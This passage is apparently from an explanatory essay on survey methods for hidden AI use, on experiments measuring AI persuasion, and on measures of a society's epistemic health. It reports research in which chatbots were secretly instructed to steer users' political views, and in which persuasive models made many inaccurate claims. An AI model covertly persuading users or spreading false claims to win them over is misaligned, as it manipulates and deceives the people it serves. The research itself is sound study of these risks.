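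Even the success of randomized response, which estimated that 63 percent voted "no", may owe something to luck. When the interviewers asked how a first, practice toss had landed, 65 percent of those who answered said heads, rather than the expected 50 percent. Some may not have tossed the coin at all. If the surplus came from people who automatically treated the coin as heads, and they did the same for the referendum question, the corrected estimate would be 90 percent. Rosenfeld and colleagues model these people differently and get 55 percent.

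The test also used an unusually sensitive question. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose counties with far more "no" votes than support for the Republican candidate for governor would suggest, because they expected people there to hide their votes. Only about 5 percent of the people they tried to reach took part. The results show that direct questions can give badly wrong answers, but not how often they do.

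### How much people usually hide

Blair and colleagues collected three decades of list experiments, up to the end of 2017. They found 264 in which the researchers had predicted the direction of misreporting and had also asked a direct question. The figures here come from *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects some of the percentages in the paper's text. Where researchers expected people to under-report something, the direct question gave estimates that were on average 3.5 percentage points lower than the list experiment. People under-reported selling their votes by 8.4 points and exaggerated their support for authoritarian governments by 14.2. Blair and colleagues found almost no evidence that people hid racial prejudice or their attitudes to gay people.

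These are differences between two methods, so they may not equal the true bias. If people also hide their views in list experiments, as some Mississippi voters apparently did, the true bias is larger. If they misunderstand the lists, it could be larger or smaller. Researchers may also have been less likely to publish list experiments that found no difference.

Still, the results are a good reason not to use list experiments by default. With typical values, a list experiment has about 14 times the variance of a direct question, so it needs 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. It is likely to be closer to the truth only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points in a study of 1,000 people, or 3.9 points in a study of 2,000. Both thresholds are above the average bias of 3.5 points.

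A double list experiment roughly halves the variance by showing everyone two different lists, one of which includes the sensitive statement. Researchers can also reduce the variance by choosing harmless statements that tend to exclude each other, so that most people give a similar total. Rosenfeld and colleagues, for instance, put paying union dues on the same list as giving money to the conservative Tea Party movement.

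### Measuring a change in hidden views

Researchers studying a diffuse effect of AI usually want to know how a view has changed, which is much harder to estimate than its level. Suppose a researcher repeats the list experiment a year later. Each year's estimate is a difference between two averages, so the change involves four averages, each with its own sampling error. With n people per group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the change is 2/√n. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 5 points, she needs about 12,500 people per group in each year, or 50,000 interviews in total. Detecting a change of half a point would take five million. With a direct question, about 1,100 people each year would be enough to detect a rise from 20 to 25 percent.

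A direct question may therefore be the better choice for measuring change, even if it gives the wrong level. If people hide 15 points of agreement in both years, subtracting one year's figure from the other removes the bias. But the bias doesn't cancel if the topic becomes less embarrassing. If true agreement stays at 35 percent while the hidden part shrinks from 15 points to 5, admitted agreement rises from 20 to 30 percent.

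People may well become more open about using AI. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), the economist Alex Imas predicts that shame about using AI will be fairly short-lived, as it was with calculators. If he is right, surveys will exaggerate the growth in AI use as people answer more honestly. A reasonable compromise is to ask most people directly each year and occasionally run a large list experiment to see whether the amount of hiding has changed.

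### When people don't follow the instructions

Indirect questions are harder to answer than direct ones, and some respondents get confused or stop paying attention. In *Sex, lies, and measurement*, Chuang, Dupas and colleagues (2021) developed simple consistency tests and tried them in surveys about sexual and reproductive health in Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire. In a double list experiment, for example, the two lists should give the same estimate for the same sensitive statement. Many respondents appeared not to follow the instructions for either list experiments or randomized response, and the researchers couldn't easily identify what kinds of people they were.

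Mistakes like these can make it look as if the list drew out more honest answers than a direct question would. Suppose 5 percent of people have done something rare, and 10 percent of respondents pick a number at random. The random answers average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five. That difference of 0.5 is the same as if half of these respondents had done it, so the estimate becomes 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50, or 9.5 percent. If a direct question had correctly found 5 percent, the researcher would conclude that nearly half of the people who had done it were hiding it. Random answers to a direct question would cause the same error, but fewer people misunderstand a direct question.

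Kuhn and Vivyan tested this in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice* (2022). They ran list experiments about voting in two countries and had measures of whether each respondent had really voted. Mistakes unrelated to embarrassment were so common in the list experiments that the direct question had a lower overall error, even though some people lied when asked directly. The usual checks did not detect these mistakes. In slides published by the World Bank, Markhof similarly reports that four methods produced very different estimates but were about equally inaccurate.

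It is therefore unsafe to assume that whichever method finds more of an embarrassing behaviour is more accurate, though researchers often do so when they have nothing to check their results against.

### An anonymous ballot

A newer method tries to give people anonymity without the puzzles. Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025), in *Unbiased and Accurate*, tested a "ballot-bag" on 8,385 young Egyptians who had applied for a job programme. The respondent writes her answer on an unsigned sheet of paper, folds it, puts it in a transparent bag and mixes it with the sheets already there. She can see that nobody will be able to find hers again. Ordinary self-completed questionnaires hide her answer only from the interviewer, because analysts can still link it to her other answers.

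The sensitive question was whether people planned to migrate to Europe without official papers. Among men, 8.7 percent said yes when asked directly and 13.2 percent said yes in the ballot-bag, while a double list experiment estimated the share at 15.3 percent. The ballot-bag's standard error was less than a third of the list experiment's.

This precision mattered when Crépon and colleagues estimated the effect of the job programme, which they had assigned at random. The ballot-bag method showed that the programme reduced the share of men planning to migrate by five percentage points, while the list experiment couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. The direct question showed a smaller but still significant fall of 2.4 points. Relative to the comparison group, the fall was 32 percent with the ballot-bag and 24 percent with the direct question, so the direct question was less misleading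 about the proportional change than about the level.

Crépon and colleagues had no record of who really planned to migrate, so the estimates from the ballot-bag and the list experiment could both be too low, although their agreement is good evidence for the ballot-bag. The team also lost bags containing about 9 percent of the answers, but adjusting for this hardly changed the results. Because the answers were anonymous, the researchers could compare only groups they had marked on the paper, such as men and women.

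The method would suit a study of AI use run in a lecture hall, where students could watch the bag fill up. It is harder to use on a forum, because members cannot check a promise that an online form is anonymous.

### Do people hide their use of AI?

In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60 percent said they used it themselves, while the figure for peers was about 90 percent. Students typically guessed that a peer used AI on four to five days a week, but their most common answer about themselves was zero to one day. Ling and colleagues conclude that students under-report their use because they want to make a good impression.

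Researchers often measure hidden behaviour indirectly by asking people about others, because respondents then don't have to admit to anything. As the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* explains, the students surveyed belong to the same population as their peers, so asking about their own AI use and about their peers' use should give about the same number. This holds only if students know how much their peers use AI.

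Students may well not know how much their peers use AI. The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, compares the gap between students' reports of their own use and their estimates of their peers' use with findings on alcohol, drugs and sex, where students often overestimate what their peers do. AI use is visible on laptop screens and people talk about it, while nobody notices a student who writes an essay alone. If students overestimate AI use in the same way, the gap is partly pluralistic ignorance. Students who believe that everyone uses AI may feel they have to use it to keep up.

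To find out which explanation was right, Ling and colleagues described the gap to other students (98 of them, according to The Hechinger Report) and asked them to explain it. Most pointed to shame or a fear of seeming incompetent, although at least one thought that a small group of heavy users made AI use look universal. These answers are evidence of how students feel, but they can't settle the question, because students who misjudge how much their peers use AI may also misjudge how honest those peers are. Imas thinks the true share is close to 90 percent, partly because ChatGPT is open on so many laptops in class, but seeing those laptops could lead students to overestimate AI use too.

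The wording may also have widened the gap. The Hechinger Report says that 90 percent of students believed "the average student" uses AI, and Imas describes a question about a representative friend. If 60 percent of students use AI, then the average student does use it, so among honest and well-informed students, 60 percent would say they use AI themselves and all would say the average student does. The paper's abstract describes the 90 percent as a share of peers, and if students did estimate a share, this objection doesn't apply. The wording also doesn't explain the gap in days per week, which could still come from shame or overestimation.

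Other surveys have used list experiments or similar methods, with mixed results. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) used a list experiment and found that almost three times as many Vietnamese undergraduates had cheated with AI as admitted it when asked directly. Igor Chirikov and colleagues also used an indirect method in a spring 2024 survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 American universities, and found that at least 9 percent of those who used AI had cheated with it. In an interview with Kapoor of UC Berkeley, Chirikov calls the figure conservative, because students had to recognise that what they were doing wasn't allowed. Indirect questions can make people more willing to admit cheating, but they still miss behaviour that people don't consider cheating.

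Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, found little sign that people who take part in paid online studies hide their use of AI. They surveyed 2,500 participants about whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. Of those asked directly, 11.3 percent said yes, while a double list experiment with the others estimated 14.2 percent. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its margin of error is about 5 points, so the data are consistent with as much as 8 points of hidden use.

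### What usage logs could settle

Sehgal and colleagues also measured ChatGPT use in studies more directly, by linking the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly to records of the studies those people had completed. An LLM then judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. By this measure, 68.4 percent had used ChatGPT on at least one study.

The 408 people are a different group from those in the survey, so we can't conclude that most users lied. But about 63 percent of people in the survey also used ChatGPT weekly. If those weekly users resembled the 408, at least 43 percent of the whole survey sample (0.63 × 68.4) had used AI on a study, which is three times the estimate from the list experiment.

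Shame is only one possible reason for such a gap. The 408 had each completed more than 1,700 studies on average during the period covered, and someone who once asked ChatGPT about a single question may have forgotten it or not thought of it as help. A list experiment doesn't correct for forgetting. The LLM also made mistakes. Its coding differed from a human coder's on 12 of 100 submissions, and one false positive among hundreds of studies is enough to count someone as having used AI.

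The logs show that most of the 408 people had used ChatGPT at least once, but it contributed to only 1 percent of their 712,930 submissions, and 5 percent of the people accounted for 64 percent of those ChatGPT-assisted submissions. A survey that asks only whether someone has ever used AI can't distinguish a person who tried it once from one who uses it every day.

Researchers would need logs and survey answers from the same people to settle the dispute about students. Suppose 60 percent of students said they had used AI in the past month, and students guessed on average that 90 percent of their peers had. If the logs showed that 75 percent had used it, students would be under-reporting their own use by 15 points and overestimating their peers' use by 15 points. If the logs showed 60 percent, the whole gap would come from pluralistic ignorance, and if they showed 90 percent, it would all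 come from under-reporting.

Students who most want to hide their AI use are probably the least likely to hand over their logs. Sehgal and colleagues could check this only in part. Of 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories, 425 agreed to share their study records, and they used ChatGPT about as much as those who did not agree. But the 767 were only about a quarter of those eligible to donate a history. Logs from one company also miss use of other chatbots, and 76.5 percent of the 408 used another AI service more than once a month. A researcher could reduce both problems by asking for records from every service, but only for a count of the days on which someone used AI, which reveals much less than the conversations.

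Logs record behaviour, so they can't show what someone privately thinks of a rent cap or of AI-written comments. Even experiments on how much AI persuades people usually rely on what participants say they believe. A secret ballot like Mississippi's is the closest equivalent to a log for opinions. Our researcher could ask the forum's moderators to hold one on whether to allow AI-written comments, and compare the result with what the same members say in their posts.

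## Measuring how much AI persuades people

A secret ballot can show what people think, but to find out whether a chatbot changed their minds, researchers run experiments that randomly assign who talks to a persuasive one. These experiments measure only part of AI's effect on a population, which also depends on how many people have such conversations in ordinary life, how long the change lasts, whether people act on it, and what they hear from the other side.

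Leaving action and opposing messages aside for now, we can multiply the parts:

average change in the population = share of people reached × change per person reached × share of the change that lasts

Suppose 5 percent of voters discuss a referendum with a persuasive chatbot, which moves them by 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and 40 percent of that change remains on voting day. The average shift across all voters is then 0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin (2025) argues that reach usually matters most because it varies most. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones. Yet most studies measure only the change per person reached.

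### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They paid 76,977 British adults to take part in three experiments. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models for two to ten turns, and then rated them again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for one of 707 positions. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

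Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people by 9.4 points in the average condition. With the best combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at first. The paper calls these units percentage points, which could be misread as the percentage of people who changed sides. They measure the average shift in opinion, so an effect of 9.4 could mean that everyone moved by 9.4 points, or that one person in five moved by 47 and the rest not at all.

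The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. In the most persuasive conditions, 30 percent of the claims were rated inaccurate in fact-checking, compared with 16 percent on average. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point to the persuasive effect.

Comparing these effects with what people can achieve helps us judge whether they are large. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) paired 6,923 participants with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

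| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The result may not apply to spoken conversation, where people don't have to type. A meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found a near-zero difference between humans and LLMs, but the seven studies it pooled tested older models, so the two findings don't conflict.

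Both experiments measured persuasion among people who were paid to discuss a political topic that someone else chose. In their 2025 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues call getting people to have these conversations a "critical bottleneck", because it is unclear how many would discuss politics with a chatbot at such length outside an experiment.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in something closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. For four weeks, participants got used to the chatbot by doing paid tasks, such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided the 3,160 who were still active into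 three groups:

- 1,422 people got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.
- 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people also kept the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey.

The hidden instruction told the chatbot to mention UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, when the conversation was already about something like jobs or taxes. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and many everyday subjects lead to it. They paid participants in all three groups for each week with at least ten conversations.

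| Movement toward the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| In points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| In support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069 standard deviations, and the effect is statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, meaning a test for movement in one direction only. Their weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up.

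The open conversation shifted views by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is roughly what one would expect from the standard experiment, since Hackenburg and colleagues had found an average shift of 15.2 points among people who disagreed at first. So the small covert effect is probably not due to unusually stubborn participants or an unusually difficult topic. It isn't due to weak models either, since both models on the platform had changed people's views of UBI substantially in a separate test with single conversations.

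### How much of the gap is missing exposure?

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested questions to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60 percent by the end of the study.

The effect of 0.034 is an average over people who encountered the topic and people who didn't. To estimate the effect per exposed person, we can divide it by the share exposed:

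0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations

This is the same calculation as for the randomised invitation to use a chatbot, and it relies on similar assumptions. The main one is that the hidden instruction changed people's views only through conversations in which the chatbot mentioned UBI. If the instruction also changed the chatbot's answers about taxes or welfare without naming UBI, part of the 0.034 comes from people the calculation treats as unexposed, and 0.057 is too high. Dividing by 0.60 also assumes that nobody with the ordinary chatbot discussed UBI. If 10 percent did, the right divisor would be 0.50, and the estimate would rise to 0.068.

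Velez and colleagues also get 0.068 (95 percent interval 0.000 to 0.136), but for a different reason. They count people as exposed only if the chatbot argued its assigned side, which leaves out neutral mentions. Being in the covert group raised the share of people with at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points.

One open conversation had more than ten times the effect of covert exposure before the adjustment, and still had at least five times the effect after it by either calculation. Missing exposure therefore explains only part of the gap.

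Timing probably explains some of the rest. People answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, whereas the covert chatbot might have last mentioned UBI weeks before the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation in which the chatbot could naturally bring up UBI within 24 hours of that survey. Among them, the effect per exposed person was 0.14, or two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This evidence is weaker because respondents weren't randomly assigned to that group, and the interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.24.

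A typical covert conversation also contained less about UBI, with 54 words in sentences that named it, compared with 212 in a typical open conversation. Someone asking about her rent may skim past a remark about UBI, while someone discussing UBI can raise objections and get answers.

Velez and colleagues also report that more exposure didn't produce a larger effect. They used people's earlier chats to predict how often the covert chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but the first group's views moved no further. Repetition may still matter. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the first group would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more, which the study was too small to detect.

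Economists make a similar adjustment for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone donates, when they calculate the persuasion rate. They divide the difference in donation rates between two groups by the difference in the groups' exposure to the message, and then by the share of people who wouldn't have donated without it. The result can depend heavily on how many people they assume saw the message. In *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric, the persuasion rate is 0.94 percent if the rhetoric reached everyone it could have reached, but about 9.45 percent if it reached a tenth of them.

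### What the field study leaves open

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracy. This seems right for a company that wants to steer its users without being noticed. Some participants noticed that even this restrained chatbot was trying to persuade them. The covert group rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher for "trying to persuade" and were slightly less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. The study also made persuasion easier than usual by paying people to chat and choosing an issue on which opinions are easy to move.

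But the study covered one issue and one covert strategy for eight weeks. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, which Velez and colleagues didn't try, or have it draw on biased sources. Participants knew they might encounter persuasive information, which could have put them on guard. The study also can't measure what participants passed on to friends outside the study.

The result also provides little evidence about people who choose to ask a chatbot about politics. Someone who asks how to vote on a ballot measure has picked the subject and will probably read the whole answer, so her conversation may be more like the open one than like a passing remark about UBI. How much this matters depends on how often people ask chatbots such questions.

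### How often people raise politics

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in September. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10 percent of conversations touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting.

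*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's public data by the newsletter Free Systems, put politics at about half a percent of American conversations in April and May. Part of the difference from Anthropic's figure of 5.75 percent may be seasonal, but most of it is probably because Free Systems used a narrow category for politics and public records, while Anthropic's figure includes anyone who asks about a social issue or a government service. Free Systems also found that the share rose by about 20 percent in states that held a primary election, and that only 3 percent of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

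These are shares of conversations, and the share of people can be much larger. The covert chatbot mentioned UBI in just 3.4 percent of its conversations but reached 60 percent of its users, because each had about 65 conversations. If 0.51 percent of conversations are about elections and every user is equally likely to start one, 28 percent of people would have at least one in 65 conversations. The true figure is probably lower, because some people care much more about politics than others. (UBI would have reached about 89 percent of the covert group if the mentions had been spread evenly.)

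Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters in these contests often know little about the options and hear few other arguments, so a chatbot's answer could influence them more than usual. Usage data can't show whether it does, but a researcher could find out by encouraging a random half of voters to consult a chatbot about their ballot and then comparing how the two halves vote.

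### How long the change lasts

In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. For the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 rated the same issues again. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

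AI's effect on people's views apparently fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60 percent of it faded every month, only 1 percent would remain after five months, but about 15 percent remained after a typical interval of ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, so their results can't be combined into one curve. Still, the ten-month result is a good reason not to extrapolate from the first month. It also suggests that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for months.

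In a pilot study on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. Secretly instructing the chatbot to defend social media, rather than to be balanced, moved people's attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and nine weeks after the instructions ended it was 0.03 and no longer significant. In the UBI experiment, they planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so we don't know how long the much larger effect of the open conversation lasted.

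People who use a chatbot every week could hear an argument again before the effect of hearing it last time has faded, but it is very hard to test whether such effects add up. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip from partisan media can last up to a week, but that detecting an accumulated effect from several would take an unrealistic number of respondents. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected data from 770 Italians who each discussed one topic with a model in four weekly sessions and reported how much their opinion had changed. Everyone in the study talked to a model, so there is no comparison group. More than two-thirds of those who registered didn't complete all four sessions, and those who did may have been the ones who enjoyed the discussions.

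### From opinion to action

Researchers often care about opinions because they expect people to act on them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured action directly. After talking with a model, British participants could sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if they entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

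In the first study, with 8,000 participants, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. In the second, with 9,950 participants, the increase was 19.7 points. Participants in the first study also donated an extra 4.9 percent of their bonus to the organisation.

The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The first study tested five models with three kinds of instructions, for a total of 15 conditions. Across these conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second study, it was 0.18.

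These correlations rest on very few data points. With 15 conditions, the 95 percent interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. With eight, the interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.60 to 0.79. The data are therefore compatible with a fairly strong relationship. The strategies in the second study also differed little in how many signatures they produced. Their effects ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points, and with about 1,000 people per strategy, chance could have caused some of that variation.

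Other results from the same experiments are better evidence that different things influence opinion and action. In conditions where people said they had learned more, opinions changed more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, so the measurements of opinion weren't just noise. But reported learning had no such relationship with signing. In the second study, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

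Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition before, while signing increased mainly among those who had. A supporter who signs because a chatbot asked her to may not have changed her opinion, so an attitude scale would miss the effect. The UBI experiment measured only attitudes, so it doesn't show whether a covert chatbot could get supporters to act.

However, signing a petition is easy, and participants could do it right after the conversation. In the comparison with professional canvassers, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 percent of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while the canvassers persuaded people to give an extra 7 percent. When the same people got another bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Voting may be harder to influence, since it takes more effort and usually happens days or weeks after a conversation with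 a chatbot.

### When both sides persuade

In all these experiments, the AI argued for only one side in each conversation. An election campaign has at least two sides, and people would hear arguments even without AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the net effect of AI persuasion depends on what it replaces. If a campaign uses a chatbot to reach people no one else would have contacted, the relevant figure from their study is AI's full effect of about 13 points. If the chatbot replaces professional canvassers, the gain is only 5.9 points.

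The effects of opposing messages can also cancel out in the average, even when the messages change many people's minds. In the UBI experiment, the covert chatbot argued against UBI with supporters and for it with opponents. Opponents moved toward UBI by 0.057 standard deviations, and supporters, who were almost twice as numerous, moved away from it by 0.022. Average support therefore rose by less than 0.01 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues could detect more than this small rise only because they knew which way the chatbot had pushed each person.

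If a chatbot argues against each user's views, a pollster who doesn't know this would see almost no change in average support, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. She could also measure how far apart people's opinions are, since the chatbot should bring them closer together. A chatbot that agrees with everyone might drive them further apart, again with little change in the average.

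## Measuring the epistemic health of a society

Persuasion experiments measure how far a chatbot moves people's opinions, but not whether those opinions become better founded. They score a shift in opinion the same way whether good evidence or a false statistic caused it. People who worry about AI and truth are usually concerned with epistemic health more broadly, and researchers have not agreed on what that includes. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, calls quantifying epistemic health "an open problem".

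### Four ways to define it

Marchal and colleagues describe several goals rather than a single definition of epistemic health. Individuals may want true and justified beliefs and the ability to think for themselves. A society may want a reliable stock of shared knowledge, or a fairer hearing for groups whose knowledge it has ignored. Because people rank these goals differently, Marchal and colleagues suggest that people could at least agree on procedures. Under these procedures, the systems that supply knowledge should be transparent, accountable, open to revision and not controlled by a single owner. This account is the broadest of the four, but a society could follow all these procedures and still hold many false beliefs.

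*Epistemic Vulnerability* (Labarre, 2025) uses a narrower definition that is easier to turn into a survey. Labarre calls a public vulnerable when many people distrust the professional news media, feel unable to tell true from false and think they often come across false information. The definition doesn't consider whether people's beliefs are true, so someone who trusts a bad newspaper, never notices its mistakes and feels able to tell true from false would count as healthy.

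*Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), a report for the think tank Demos, defines epistemic security as "a society's collective ability to yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information". An earlier report, *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), stressed the ability to avert threats to the processes behind reliable information. A society could therefore score well on a measure based on the newer definition simply because nobody has attacked it yet.

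*Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes an exercise in September 2025 in which 30 experts worked through four imagined crises, including a bank run fuelled by deepfakes and a legal system that can no longer rely on its digital records. They mapped how each crisis would spread and identified seven areas for action, from local news to cybersecurity. This is a good way to find weak points that a survey of citizens would miss, but it produces no number, so it can't show whether Britain is more secure than it was last year.

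*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) discusses humanity's capacity "to form accurate beliefs, reason well, and maintain a healthy information environment". It describes three ways AI could damage that capacity: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a tool), and feedback loops in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output. Because these are possible causes of decline, a researcher should keep them out of her measure of the outcome. If she included offloading in the measure, it would get worse whenever people used AI more, even if they reasoned as well as before.

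### Six parts that a researcher can observe

None of these accounts includes everything, but between them they suggest six parts.

**Accuracy of beliefs.** A researcher can ask a random sample of adults whether certain statements are true and record how often they are right. The main flaw is that the result depends on which statements she picks. Different people may get questions about vaccines and nuclear power wrong, so she should draw statements at random from a large pool. Studies of AI often don't measure the accuracy of people's beliefs directly. The large British persuasion experiments, for example, checked how accurate the models' claims were, but researchers would need to quiz participants afterwards to learn how many of the false claims they believed.

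People's confidence should match their accuracy, so about 80 percent of the statements they say they are 80 percent sure of should be true. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, suggests testing AI systems' probability estimates with scoring rules that reward honesty. The same rules work for people. One of them, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a statement scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false.

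A person can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. If half the statements in a quiz are true, answering "50 percent" every time matches confidence to accuracy, so researchers should report calibration together with accuracy. AI could plausibly make people's calibration worse. Marchal and colleagues note that language models tend to be overconfident, which can make it harder for users to assess what they read. To find out whether users become overconfident too, researchers would have to ask them how likely they think statements are to be true, both before and after they use a chatbot.

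A researcher can measure how well people check claims without AI by giving them unfamiliar claims and half an hour with a search engine and a library, but no chatbot. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so she has to remove the summaries and test people under conditions they rarely meet. It is debatable how much a decline in this ability would matter if reliable AI were always available.

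This part has the most direct experimental evidence. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which people who had help from AI gave up more easily and did worse when they had to work alone. Earlier evidence was mostly correlational. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites Gerlich's finding that frequent users of AI tools performed worse on critical thinking, but this could also be because people who dislike thinking hard use AI more. The trials avoid this problem, but the review calls for controlled and long-term studies of people who keep offloading their thinking to AI, and Marchal and colleagues warn that a loss of skill may take years to appear.

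**Variety of sources.** Counting sources is misleading if nearly everyone uses the same one. A better measure is the effective number of sources:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + ...)

Here each s is one source's share of people's attention. Labarre uses the same formula to count political parties. If ten sources each get a tenth of the attention, the effective number is 10. If one of them is a chatbot that gets half, and the other nine share the rest equally, the effective number falls to 3.6.

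The formula treats sources with different names as independent, even if their owners all draft articles with the same model. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 percent of US news articles, and they warn that AI agents could create a false consensus by producing content that appears to come from several independent sources. Sourati and colleagues found that writing styles have become more uniform since ChatGPT. This is the closest evidence so far, but people can get their information from different places and still write alike.

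**Trust in reliable sources.** Many surveys measure how much people trust the media or the government. Seger reports that 43 percent of Britons consider their government trustworthy. Whether that is too low depends on how trustworthy the government is. A more useful measure is the gap between people's trust in reliable sources and their trust in unreliable ones. Suppose trust in reliable sources rises from 60 to 70 on a 100-point scale while trust in unreliable ones rises from 30 to 45. Average trust rises, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 25.

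A researcher who wants to test whether chatbot users become better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones has to decide which sources are reliable, and many people will dispute the list. The researcher could use scores like those Forethought proposes, which rate public figures and organisations on whether their factual claims agreed with primary sources, their predictions came true and they kept their promises. People could improve their scores by making only dull, safe claims or by deleting old posts, so Forethought suggests tracking both.

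One measure of a society's epistemic health is how quickly it corrects errors. On the social network X, users can write short corrections called community notes, which appear under a post if readers across the political spectrum find them helpful. A researcher could measure the median time between a false post and its note. Forethought describes the first notes written by bots, which still need human approval but may appear much sooner. Faster notes don't necessarily change beliefs faster, so the researcher should also survey people about a false claim at intervals and record how long it takes half of those who believed it to give it up.

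Both measures miss errors that nobody notices, so a society that never detects its mistakes would have no slow corrections on record. They also miss most of what people say in private. Seger describes how false rumours about Metro Bank's stability spread on WhatsApp in 2019 and led customers to withdraw money, although the bank was solvent. An archive of public posts would contain few of those messages.

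### When people learn more and the group knows less

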